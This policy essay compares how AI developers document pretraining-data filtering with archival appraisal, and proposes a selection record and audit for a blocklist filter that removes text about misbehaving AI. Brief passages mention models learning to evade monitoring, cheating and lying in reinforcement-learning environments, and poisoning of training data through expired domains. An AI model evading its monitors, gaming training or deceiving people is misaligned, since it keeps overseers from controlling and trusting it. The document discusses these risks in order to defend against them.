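Even a carefully completed form can mislead if it describes a varied collection as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) discusses XtremeSpeech, a collection of extreme speech from four countries with an otherwise exemplary data statement. Agreement on the Kenyan labels was only 0.13, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader who judged those labels by the description of the whole collection would trust them far too much. A single card for a pretraining corpus has the same problem on a larger scale, since a filter may work well on news articles and badly on transcripts.

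*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that datasheets describe datasets without measuring their quality, and proposes a scoring system that people or language models can apply. NeurIPS introduced new hosting and metadata requirements for its 2025 datasets track. Both could improve how developers describe what a dataset contains. But no scoring system can detect whether a developer has left a rejected source out of the documentation unless the developer kept some record of rejecting it.

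### Corpora that outsiders can inspect

Most of the datasets in these studies are small compared with a pretraining corpus. Developers seldom publish their pretraining corpora. OpenAI, for example, released a list of the most common websites in WebText but never the text. The corpora that have been published are the best available test of how much a corpus builder can explain. The details of the first three corpora in the table come from Desai and colleagues.

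| Corpus | Makers | Exclusions they explained | What outsiders can examine | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Volunteers who later formed the non-profit EleutherAI | Some whole sources, with reasons; their position on copyright | Descriptions of each part, and code for rebuilding some of them | Went offline after a copyright complaint about one part, Books3; people still use copies |
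| ROOTS | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | Many filtering decisions | A public search tool; large parts to download and the rest on request | Trained BLOOM, a multilingual model |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | Many filtering decisions | The text, the code and a tool for exploring it | Trained OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3; people can ask for their personal information to be removed |
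| Common Pile | Researchers from about a dozen organizations | Unsuitable licenses; named sources with unreliable ones | The text before and after filtering, and the code | Trained two models with 7 billion parameters |
| Common Corpus | PleIAs, a French company, with public and non-profit partners | Copyright rules; a reason for filtering old texts | The text, with information about each document, and the cleaning tools | Trained two smaller models |

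The Pile paper includes something close to an archivist's list of rejected alternatives. It explains that the dataset leaves out the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in the US Congress, because it contains a large amount of extremely racist material, and leaves out fan fiction because other text was easier to obtain. Few archivists would discard a legislature's debates for being racist. But because the paper gives the reason, a developer who thinks a model should know how segregationists argued can see what is missing and add it.

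ROOTS is the clearest case of wide participation, with a thousand people involved in what its makers described as a collaborative and value-driven effort. They still relied on word lists, the crudest of the common filters, and removed documents in which too high a proportion of words appeared on a list of flagged terms for that language. C4's makers had rejected a page for a single flagged word, while the Pile's makers mostly documented toxic language without removing it.

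In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus restricted to text in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. Its 30 sources include court decisions, patents, old books, scientific papers and software. They worried most about "license laundering", in which someone republishes a text they don't own under a license they had no right to grant. They name three sources they excluded for this reason: OpenAlex (a catalog of scientific papers), a Hacker News dataset, and YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts). In place of YouTube Commons, they chose over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. For web pages, they used software to search 52 crawls for signs of an open license. Because a license on a page may apply only to a photograph, people then checked the thousand largest sites and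 kept those where the license covered everything.

Before training their models, Kandpal and colleagues also filtered for language, quality, scanning errors and abuse, but they explain these filters much more briefly. They say the abuse filter is meant to reduce "toxic or inappropriate content", which would not tell the writer of a removed document what was wrong with it. However, they published both the raw and the filtered corpus, so an outsider can compare the two and read what was rejected. This makes up for a good deal of the missing explanation, though no form in the first table requires publishing both versions.

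Kandpal and colleagues also measured one drawback of their licensing rule by training models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on their openly licensed text did well on science questions but was worse than models trained on ordinary web text at completing descriptions of everyday situations. They suggest that their corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. People who write about subjects like gardening seldom attach an open license, so the rule also excludes much writing about ordinary life. The tests covered only knowledge and common sense, so they do not show how the licensing rule or the abuse filter affected the models' behavior.

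Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) used similar licensing rules in *Common Corpus* but reached different decisions. Their scientific collection depends largely on OpenAlex, and they included 2 million transcripts from YouTube Commons, which their own company had made. Kandpal and colleagues say that OpenAlex gives inaccurate licensing information and that Common Corpus does not keep full licensing details for every document. Langlais and colleagues now say that each document carries a license, but elsewhere in the paper they claim this only for "the vast majority of the corpus". An outsider can see what the two teams disagree about, and could settle part of it by checking the licenses of a random sample of OpenAlex papers.

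In Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues also judged old texts by present ethical standards, which Booms would have objected to. Many of the corpus's books and newspapers are at least 80 years old, and the team ran a modern toxicity classifier over the public domain texts because many did not meet those standards. They argue that training on such texts would spread harmful language. This is a legitimate reason, and they published the classifier so anyone can test it, but it is a single reason applied to a collection that spans several centuries and more than a dozen languages. An archivist would want to know whether the classifier treats an abolitionist who quotes a slaveholder differently from the slaveholder.

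Two other choices in Common Corpus would trouble an archivist more. To protect privacy, Langlais and colleagues replaced phone numbers and email addresses with realistic invented ones, because they feared that deletions or placeholders would leave models unable to handle real numbers and addresses. They also used a language model to repair badly scanned pages, and concede that on very damaged text it may rewrite more than it corrects. When an archivist blacks out a name, readers can see that something is missing, but someone studying Common Corpus could mistake an invented phone number for a real one, or a model's guess for the original text.

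The Allen Institute published the training data for Olmo 3 and the code that selected it. The institute explains its selection in detail, but the reason it gives for a filter is usually that the filter improved benchmark scores.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Swiss model Apertus in 2025. Its developers identified websites that were refusing AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. This is a form of reappraisal because the developers applied the owners' later decisions to text already collected.

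Publishing a corpus also makes it easier to challenge. A copyright owner can search The Pile for a book and demand its removal, but will find it much harder to prove what is in a corpus that a company has kept private. Langlais and colleagues list several other public resources that disappeared suddenly, including a Dutch model and a widely used set of math problems. The LAION image collection went offline because it contained images of child sexual abuse, and its makers re-released it after removing the suspected images.

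Some of these removals were plainly right, but each made earlier research harder to repeat. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend storing a dataset's description separately, at a permanent address, so that the description remains if the data is lost. Similarly, when US federal archivists withdraw a restricted document from a folder, they leave a sheet in its place to record the removal.

### Tracing text to its owner

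The last two large corpora in the table exist because of concerns about copyright, and both teams draw on the Data Provenance Initiative, a project in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues trace AI datasets to their sources and licenses. In 2023 they audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license over 70 percent of the time. Langlais and colleagues cite the project's 2024 estimate that 45 percent of C4 came from sites whose terms of service by then restricted crawling.

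Writers and artists want payment, credit and control over how others use their work, and a developer can respect their terms only if someone has recorded them. License information is also short and uniform enough for software to process, so a developer can remove every document under a certain license in an afternoon. Companies have a reason to keep this information because it can prevent lawsuits.

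Archival scholars mean much more by provenance, and from their point of view this approach reduces a text's creators to whoever owns the rights. Tom Nesmith illustrated the wider meaning with a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803, while working for the North West Company. The journal depended on Aboriginal people, who had long written on birchbark, and on their relations with European traders. Its history also includes Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors who published it in 1999. A field for the copyright holder would omit nearly all of this.

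Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor argued in 2016 that archivists have responsibilities to the people described in records, to users and to the wider community, as well as to creators. The Common Pile, which draws on 40 million pages of public-domain US court decisions, shows why this matters. The defendants and victims named in the decisions own no copyright in them, so checking the license would reveal no problem. The privacy filter removed only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

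The criticism is right about such cases but hard to act on, because nobody can write a history like Nesmith's for each of 10 billion web pages. But a team could write one for each of the Common Pile's 30 sources, covering who took part, whom the text describes and what those people expected to happen to it. The team would need people trained to interpret records, because filling in a form would not be enough.

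For alignment, the license is one of the least informative facts about a text. It establishes whether a developer may use a forum's posts, but not what conduct they depict, such as whether the members were comforting or threatening one another.

### Search tools and finding aids

An archive's readers usually start with a finding aid rather than a full-text search, since until recently computers could not read the text in most archives. The finding aid explains who created a body of records, when and why, how the records are arranged, and roughly what each box contains.

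*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) describes software that can search and count text in ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The software can find every document that contains a given phrase, and it can count the documents, websites, repeated passages or email addresses in a whole corpus. When there are too many different phrases to store, it saves memory by converting each one to a short code and counting the codes. Two phrases occasionally share a code, so some counts are slightly too high.

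Several of the results were not in the corpora's documentation. About half the documents in RedPajama, an imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. Four of the ten corpora contained documents made up only of spaces. The longest document in both RedPajama and The Pile was an encyclopedia of the social sciences from Books3, about 28 million tokens long. In C4, a row of ten question marks appeared 9 million times.

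A finding aid probably wouldn't reveal any of that, because archivists seldom count punctuation. But a search tool is of limited use to someone who doesn't already know what to look for. It also can't show why something is missing. If a search for a dialect word returns nothing, perhaps nobody wrote it online, the crawler missed the pages, or a filter removed them.

ISAD(G), the international standard for describing archives, includes an element for information about appraisal and destruction. A reader who finds few case files from 1962 can learn there that an archivist destroyed most of them and kept a sample. Corpus builders could add an equivalent entry to their documentation, listing how many documents each filter removed from each source.

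Developers could also use the search tools on the text their filters rejected, since Elazar and colleagues designed the software so that people can add other corpora. They might then find that a dialect word appears 40,000 times in the rejected pages and twice in the pages they kept.

Newer tools start from the model's output. The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace takes an answer from one of its models and finds passages in the training data that match it word for word. This partly restores the reader's ability to look up a source, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. The tool also can't find text that the developer discarded.

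### Data without reasons, and reasons without data

Open data lets outsiders check a selection even if nobody has explained it. Dodge and colleagues could work out what C4's word list had removed because they could reproduce the filtering. But they could not tell from the data whether C4's makers had expected to lose so much African American English, had tried a different list, or had considered the loss acceptable. An outsider who wants a filter changed also needs to know who can change it, and the corpus does not contain that information.

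Written reasons for selecting data can help even when the data is secret or no longer available. Desai and colleagues argue that developers who cannot share a corpus should still explain how and why they chose it, because this helps people understand the resulting model's limits. The Pile's explanation for excluding the Congressional Record is still useful, although its makers no longer distribute the corpus.

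However, when a developer explains its filtering decisions without releasing the data, readers have to take the explanation on trust. The FBI gave a clear reason for destroying field office files, that headquarters held copies or summaries, but archivists couldn't tell how far it was true until they opened the files. A developer that keeps its corpus secret could let outsiders draw and read a sample of the text its filters rejected. This would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the corpus, and it would give other people some grounds for believing the explanation.

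## What frontier developers and the law disclose

The developers of the most capable models do not publish their pretraining text or samples of what their filters rejected. Outsiders depend on what these companies write about the data, mostly in system cards and summaries of training content. A system card, or model card, is a report that accompanies a new model and mainly covers its abilities and safety tests. The European Union has required the summaries for new models since August 2025.

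### Three developers' accounts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, came out on September 1. It has more than 200 pages and describes the training data in one paragraph. That paragraph lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text. It mentions deduplication and classification as filtering methods but does not explain what the classifiers looked for. Version 5.2 followed in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the new card's description of the training data.

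Anthropic's earlier disclosure was slightly more specific. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which also mentioned paid contractors and users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which calls the datasets "diverse" and says OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* was more specific, naming three kinds of source: the public internet, business partners, and the company's own users, trainers and researchers.

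Elsewhere in the September card, OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements extended from "the composition of our pre-training data" to its grading during reinforcement learning. A leading developer has thus said publicly that it chose pretraining text to improve alignment. OpenAI doesn't specify in the section on data which text it added, removed or upsampled. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But OpenAI changed several stages of training at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from the data.

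OpenAI disclosed more in the document it wrote for the EU, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table combines that summary with the card and adds Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | System card, September 1, 2026 | EU summary, September 2, and system card, September 3, 2026 | EU summary, July 2, 2026 |
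| Sources | Public web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic text | Common Crawl and other public datasets, OpenAI's own crawl, data from partners and users, synthetic text, examples written by professionals | Web pages on education, government, law and research; private datasets; user data; synthetic text |
| Filtering | Deduplication and classification | Deduplication; filters for quality, safety, personal information, illegal material and piracy | Deduplication; quality and safety filters, which "may" remove violent or pornographic material |
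| Text chosen for alignment | Not mentioned in the data section | Composition of the pretraining data, without details; synthetic examples for safety | Not mentioned, apart from safety filtering |
| Reasons for filtering | Not given in the data section | Quality, safety, privacy and legal compliance | To reduce risks and make the data more reliable |

The EU summaries give some information about sources but very little about selection. OpenAI names Common Crawl without specifying which dumps it used. It sorts the sites its own crawler visited into categories, such as patent repositories and "community and general-interest sites". Outsiders can look up the criteria for only two of its exclusions, both of which protect rights holders. OpenAI designed its crawler to obey robots.txt, and it consults a US government list of notorious markets for pirated goods when deciding which sites to leave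 out.

In the same document, OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names only its own crawler, GPTBot. But OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else, perhaps Common Crawl, presumably collected the earliest pages. Readers can't find out who it was or what they skipped.

OpenAI discloses more about text it adds. It used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models to write synthetic data, including for languages, subjects and tasks where it judged specialized data scarce. Samuels would have recognized this as planning to fill gaps. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of their work. It lists safety among the purposes of the synthetic data, but does not say what conduct the safety examples depict or whether it used them in pretraining or later.

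A former member of the abusive immigration forum could not tell from OpenAI's summary whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the forum's posts. The forum is a community site, and its threads might have failed a safety filter. The summary would be equally accurate whether OpenAI had used the whole forum, only the polite parts or none of it.

Google's answers are vaguer. Instead of the list of large public datasets that the form calls for, Google wrote that its datasets cover sectors such as education and law. Instead of the period of collection, it gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025. It also wrote that filtering "may" remove violent material, which leaves unclear whether it did and whether war reporting counts as violent.

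### What the EU requires

The obligation comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that modifies another company's model has to describe only the data it used for the modification.

The requirement took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site. The Commission could not fine anyone under this part of the Act until August 2, 2026, when enforcement began as planned. The law firm Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

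Companies fill in a standard form, which the European Commission published in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and calls a "common minimal baseline". They describe six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. For crawled pages, they have to name the crawler and summarize the most relevant domains, which the Commission defines as the top tenth by amount of content. The requirement is lower for small companies.

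The form has much less on filtering. A provider must explain how it respected copyright owners' refusals and how it removed illegal content. An optional box is for other information about processing. OpenAI wrote "N/A" there, and Google left it blank. A provider could answer every required question truthfully and in detail without mentioning a quality threshold or an alignment filter.

This follows from the purpose of the law. The Commission wants the summaries to help people with legitimate interests, "such as copyright holders", exercise their rights. Copyright holders need to know what went into a corpus, but someone whose dialect a filter removed, or who wants to know why a model is evasive about a subject, needs to know what was taken out and why.

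The required figures are also very rough. A provider reports the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European policy group Open Future, criticizes the Commission for accepting ranges like these instead of exact figures for size, composition and provenance.

### How well companies comply

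Early in 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries on August 7. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, plus 46 models for which the lab thinks the law requires a summary but could not find one. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but the list now also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

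The threat of fines has therefore probably increased the number of summaries, but most are still uninformative. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | PleIAs | A+ | A+ |
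| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These judgments come from researchers who want more disclosure, and the Commission might be more lenient. But some faults are matters of fact. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form calls for domain names. Most companies that used Common Crawl did not specify the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had started from. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

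Google files one summary for a whole family of models, and OpenAI applies its summary for GPT-6 Astra to later releases. If either company changes its filters between releases, readers will not know unless the company revises its summary. Anthropic files a separate summary for each model, such as its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, because models in the same family often differ in important ways.

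### California's law and the Transparency Index

A California law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring reasons. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system dating from 2022 or later has had to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets. Most of the law's twelve items, such as sources, copyright, personal information and synthetic data, resemble the EU's. But developers must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.

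An alignment filter modifies data for a purpose, so this item ought to cover it, but a developer can probably comply by writing only that it filters data to improve quality and safety. The legislature did not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it set no specific penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted short, general documents. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

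Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' voluntary disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in December 2025, when training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers had replaced many of the questions and added several secretive companies. The 2024 rise was also partly due to a change in method, as the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports, which included information that had not been public.

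A point in the Index does not always reveal how a company selects data. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic a point for disclosing its crawler's name and how website owners can refuse it. That information helps a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of a corpus, but a company can provide it without revealing anything about its filters. IBM scored 95, the highest total in that edition, yet the Dublin lab lists four of its Granite models as missing EU summaries.

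### Reasons for secrecy

Archives also hold material the public isn't allowed to read, such as medical files and weapons plans. Archivists usually describe the class of record, withhold the individual items, and let someone with clearance check the decision. The court-ordered appraisal of the FBI's files worked this way. Similarly, a US agency sued for withholding documents usually has to list them and justify withholding each one, under a rule a court established in 1973.

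Developers could do the same unless describing a class of text is itself harmful. Whether it is depends on the reason for secrecy.

**Trade secrets.** A developer may spend millions of dollars finding out which mixture of text works best, and a competitor who saw the exact proportions could skip that work. EU lawmakers accepted this concern in the AI Act's preamble, which says the summaries should take trade secrets into account. Open Future (2024) replied that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse where the public has legitimate reasons to know. An archivist would disclose classes of material rather than individual items. A developer can reveal that it removed descriptions of how companies monitor their models, and explain why, without publishing the classifier that found them.

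The argument is weaker for the domain names that the EU wants. Anthropic points out in its system card that website operators can easily identify when its crawler has visited. So each owner can already find out whether their own site was crawled, and only the complete list is secret. But owners can't find out whether any of their pages survived the filters.

PleIAs and the Swiss AI Initiative disclose far more than OpenAI does, but openness is a large part of what they offer, so they risk less by disclosing. Nvidia's B is better evidence that a commercial company can disclose more without serious harm to its business, though Nvidia earns most of its money from chips.

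**Litigation.** A company being sued over its training data has a reason to keep quiet about its sources, though companies seldom say so in writing. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AI Accountability Lab found that no provider's summary mentioned the data sources disputed in current lawsuits. The company's interest in secrecy does not justify it to anyone else. In the FBI case, the appeal court treated an agency's wish to be rid of records about its own mistakes as a reason for more supervision.

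Lawsuits have also shown that outsiders can inspect a secret corpus. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search training data on computers OpenAI controlled. The experts were looking for the newspaper's articles, but a researcher could use the same arrangement to read a random sample of rejected documents.

If a developer removes papers on making pathogens more infectious, a list of those papers would help people who want to misuse the research find it. The developer should withhold the list, as an archivist would. But O'Brien and colleagues disclosed that they had filtered out hazardous knowledge and reported what the filtering achieved, so describing the kind of material removed does not seem dangerous.

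A published description of a data filter may end up in a model's training data, a problem with no archival counterpart. Suppose a developer removes text about how it monitors its model so that the model can't learn to evade the monitoring. If the developer explains in detail what it removed, crawlers will collect the explanation, and the next corpus may contain a summary of the missing text. The developer can exclude its own document but will have trouble finding every blog post that quotes it. Developers should therefore describe such filters less specifically than others and give the details to an inspector.

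Someone who knows where a developer gets its text can poison the training data by planting harmful documents there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that some large image datasets listed web addresses on expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01 percent of the images in one of the datasets. Publishing exact filter rules would also help an attacker by showing what kind of document passes.

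This is a strong reason not to publish a list of sources before training. It is much weaker afterward, since nobody can add documents to a corpus that has already been used, although the developer may return to the same sites for its next model. A developer could publish its list of domains after a delay, as archives do with closed files. If it invited comments on its filtering plan before training, it would have to describe classes of text without listing site addresses. The drawback is that commenters could not check individual sites.

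Developers already give outsiders confidential access to other sensitive material. Anthropic lets external testers examine its models with and without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, were among those who tested Mythos 5.1. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic also published a review of training data that covers cheating and lying in its reinforcement learning environments. Letting an outside group read a few thousand rejected web pages would be less risky than giving it a model without safeguards.

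### A constitution but no collecting policy

Two of these companies have published long statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic writes that post-training aims to make Claude act by the values in its constitution. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it teaches its models to understand through a large set of examples. Outsiders can argue with either document and test whether a model follows it. They can also compare versions and ask why the company changed a passage.

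Neither company has published a comparable statement about its pretraining text, which would be the equivalent of the Hoover archives' collection development policy. A constitution serves some of the purposes of a mission statement. A reader of Claude's constitution knows that Anthropic wants an honest assistant, but not whether Anthropic removes fiction about deceptive machines, keeps it, or adds stories in which machines tell the truth. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that these choices can change a model's behavior even when the post-training is the same.

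Anthropic might answer that it has explained some of this in its research, such as Kutasov and colleagues' work with stories about well-behaved AI systems, but those were experiments, mostly on older models. The data paragraph in the Fable 5.1 card mentions synthetic text "generated by other models", but readers can't tell from it whether that text includes such stories.

Companies may also have avoided such a statement because it would be harder to write than a constitution. A constitution describes an ideal, so a company can publish one even if its model falls short. A collecting policy would describe what the company did with trillions of tokens, much of which its staff never read. Copyright has nevertheless led to rules of this kind. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic (2026) began recognizing a signal that website owners can use to refuse AI training, and it published how the signal interacts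 with the older robots.txt rules. But a novelist who writes about a treacherous robot still has no way to learn how Anthropic will treat the book.

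## A selection record for one alignment filter

A developer could inform the novelist through a selection record, a document that states what the developer kept or excluded, by what criteria, who decided, why, and how the decision affected the model. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI is a good test case because they describe it in detail and it would almost certainly catch a novel about a treacherous robot.

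The list has 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 terms is enough to remove a document. The others remove a document only when one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", appears anywhere in it together with one of 336 other terms, such as "evil" or "goals". The filter could therefore remove a report on a robot soccer match because it contains the words "robot" and "goals".

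The filter also ignores capital letters and context, so "transformer", one of the 221, matches pages about electrical substations. The 20 most common triggers include "MI" paired with "risk". Tice and colleagues class this pair as AI safety vocabulary, with "MI" presumably short for machine intelligence, but doctors use "MI" for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. Tice and colleagues do not report how much cardiology text the filter removed.

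### The proposed record

The record below is a proposal that no developer has adopted. In it, a hypothetical company wants to use this filter on a model for public release, despite the doubts of the filter's makers. The facts about the list and its effects come from the makers' paper. Anything marked "assumed" is illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Archival practice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | To stop one English-language model from learning to expect AI systems to misbehave. Approval: head of pretraining and a reviewer outside the team (assumed) | Mission statements; the Archivist's approval of records schedules |
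| Criteria and their authors | 685 terms in nine categories. Authors: the research team. Aim: catch all 230 labeled examples of hostile machines and other non-human minds, and remove less than 10 percent of the text | Appraisal memoranda |
| Alternatives considered | Add documents about well-behaved AI systems and remove nothing (did better in tests). Have a language model check each flagged document (effect on the model untested). Remove only descriptions of how developers monitor models (untested) | Canadian archivists' written hypotheses |
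| Amounts removed | 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens (9.3 percent). Source: web pages, with a list of sites attached (assumed). Language: English. Genre (assumed): science and software 50 percent, news and essays 30, fiction 8, other 12, including 0.5 from disabled people writing about robotic aids | Profiles of each FBI file classification |
| Audit results | Mistaken removals: 12 percent overall, against a limit of 10; 40 percent among posts about robotic aids (all assumed). Action: drop "MI", require paired words to share a sentence, repeat the audit | Random sampling of FBI files |
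| People consulted | Five novelists, five science journalists and ten users of robotic aids, all paid, with their objections and the developer's answers (assumed) | Participatory appraisal; public comment on schedules |
| Measured effect on the model | Misaligned choices on article questions: 45 percent without the filter and 31 with it; after post-training, 35 and 31. Average on seven ability tests: 49 and 48. One training run each | None, since archivists cannot run this kind of test |
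| Kept for reappraisal | Every removed document, with its address, crawl date and matching terms, for ten years (assumed) | Reappraisal; sheets that mark withdrawn documents |
| Who may see what | Everyone: this record. Outside reviewers: the term list and random samples of removed text. Everyone, once training ends: the term list (assumed) | Restricted files and closure periods |
| Review date | Before the next model's pretraining, and within a year at the latest (assumed) | Revision dates in documentation strategies |

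A company that filled in the alternatives honestly would have trouble getting this filter approved, because the first alternative worked better. Tice and colleagues built the filter as an experiment, but a company choosing data for a product would need another reason to use it.

Recording who wrote the criteria is easy, but it doesn't make the criteria any better. Ciaran Trace argued in 2010 that because value is subjective, the most archivists can do is be open about the ideas and processes behind their decisions. Slides from the International Council on Archives (2023) set this view beside Schellenberg's, that appraisal needs thorough analysis rather than intuition. A developer needs both openness and analysis. With openness, a cardiologist would know whom to complain to about "MI", but someone has to analyze the removed text to discover the problem.

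Counting what a filter removed can also reveal selections that nobody intended. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that a bug limited their collection of computer code to files under the GPL family of licenses. The counts need units too. Tice and colleagues report that their filter flagged 7.88 percent of midtraining data, but their count of unique tokens implies 6.8 percent. Perhaps one figure is a share of documents and the other a share of tokens.

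The removed text takes little space to store. At about four characters per token, 46.5 billion tokens of English take up roughly 190 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) went further in *FineWeb2* and published their corpus of over 1,000 languages as it stood after deduplication and before quality filtering, so anyone who dislikes their filters can start again from that version.

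A developer may not be free to publish removed text that contains personal details or copyrighted work. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a tool that lets outsiders search the ROOTS corpus and comment on its sources without having full access to it. A similar tool would let the novelist search the removed text for the book.

### The audit

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the filter removed 46.5 million documents. To audit the filter, someone outside the team draws 1,000 of these at random, and two readers decide whether each one really discusses AI or shows a non-human mind in conflict with people. Suppose 120 do neither.

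The estimated error is then 12 percent. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the margin on that estimate is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points either way. The filter would have removed about 5.6 million documents by mistake, and the true number probably lies between 4.6 and 6.5 million. The assumed 12 percent may well flatter this filter, since its makers accepted many false alarms.

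The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the corpus size. A company that removes a thousand times as many documents can also sample 1,000 of them and get the same precision.

However, a sample of 1,000 reveals almost nothing about small groups. If disabled people's posts about robotic aids make up 0.5 percent of the removals, the sample will contain about five of them. If two of the five were mistakes, the true rate for the group could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of 400 from that group. The margin is widest when the error is 50 percent, and even then it is

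1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 points. Suppose the readers find 160 mistakes among the 400. The group's error is then 40 percent, more than three times the overall rate, and about 93,000 of its 232,500 posts should have stayed in the corpus. Those 93,000 are less than 2 percent of all the mistakes, so the developer could leave every one of them uncorrected and the overall figure would barely move.

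Somebody has to find the group's posts before anyone can sample them. A search for "my exoskeleton" might be enough here. Posts in a dialect are harder to find because the software that labels dialects is unreliable, so readers would have to check its labels as well as the removals.

Neither margin accounts for disagreement between the readers. If one reader counts 90 mistakes in the main sample and the other counts 150, their estimates are 9 and 15 percent, and the developer should report both. A wide gap probably means that the purpose in the first field is too vague for two people to apply the same way.

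The readers should also look at what the filter kept. The list's makers built it around the 230 labeled examples, so catching those examples does not show how much it misses elsewhere. If 5 of 1,000 kept documents turned out to be about hostile machines (another assumed figure), the filter would have missed roughly 2.3 million such documents.

The developer has to choose the 10 percent limit before the readers start. Otherwise a team that has already built its corpus will be tempted to decide that 12 percent is acceptable.

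### Participatory appraisal

Hired readers can tell whether a post is about AI, but they may not know what a community would lose if the post were removed. In participatory appraisal, archivists share that judgment with the people who made the records. Shilton and Srinivasan argued for this approach in *Participatory Appraisal and Arrangement for Multicultural Archival Collections* (2007) because archives had often built collections about minority communities without involving them. They wanted community members to help decide what counts as a record, which records to keep, and how to arrange and describe them.

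One example comes from the Portland Museum of Art, whose curators asked Tlingit people about the museum's Northwest Coast Indian collection. The curators expected to learn where the objects came from and what people used them for, but the Tlingit visitors treated the objects as reminders of particular histories and stories, none of which had appeared in the displays. Anyone appraising the collection by craftsmanship or function would have missed what its makers' community valued in it.

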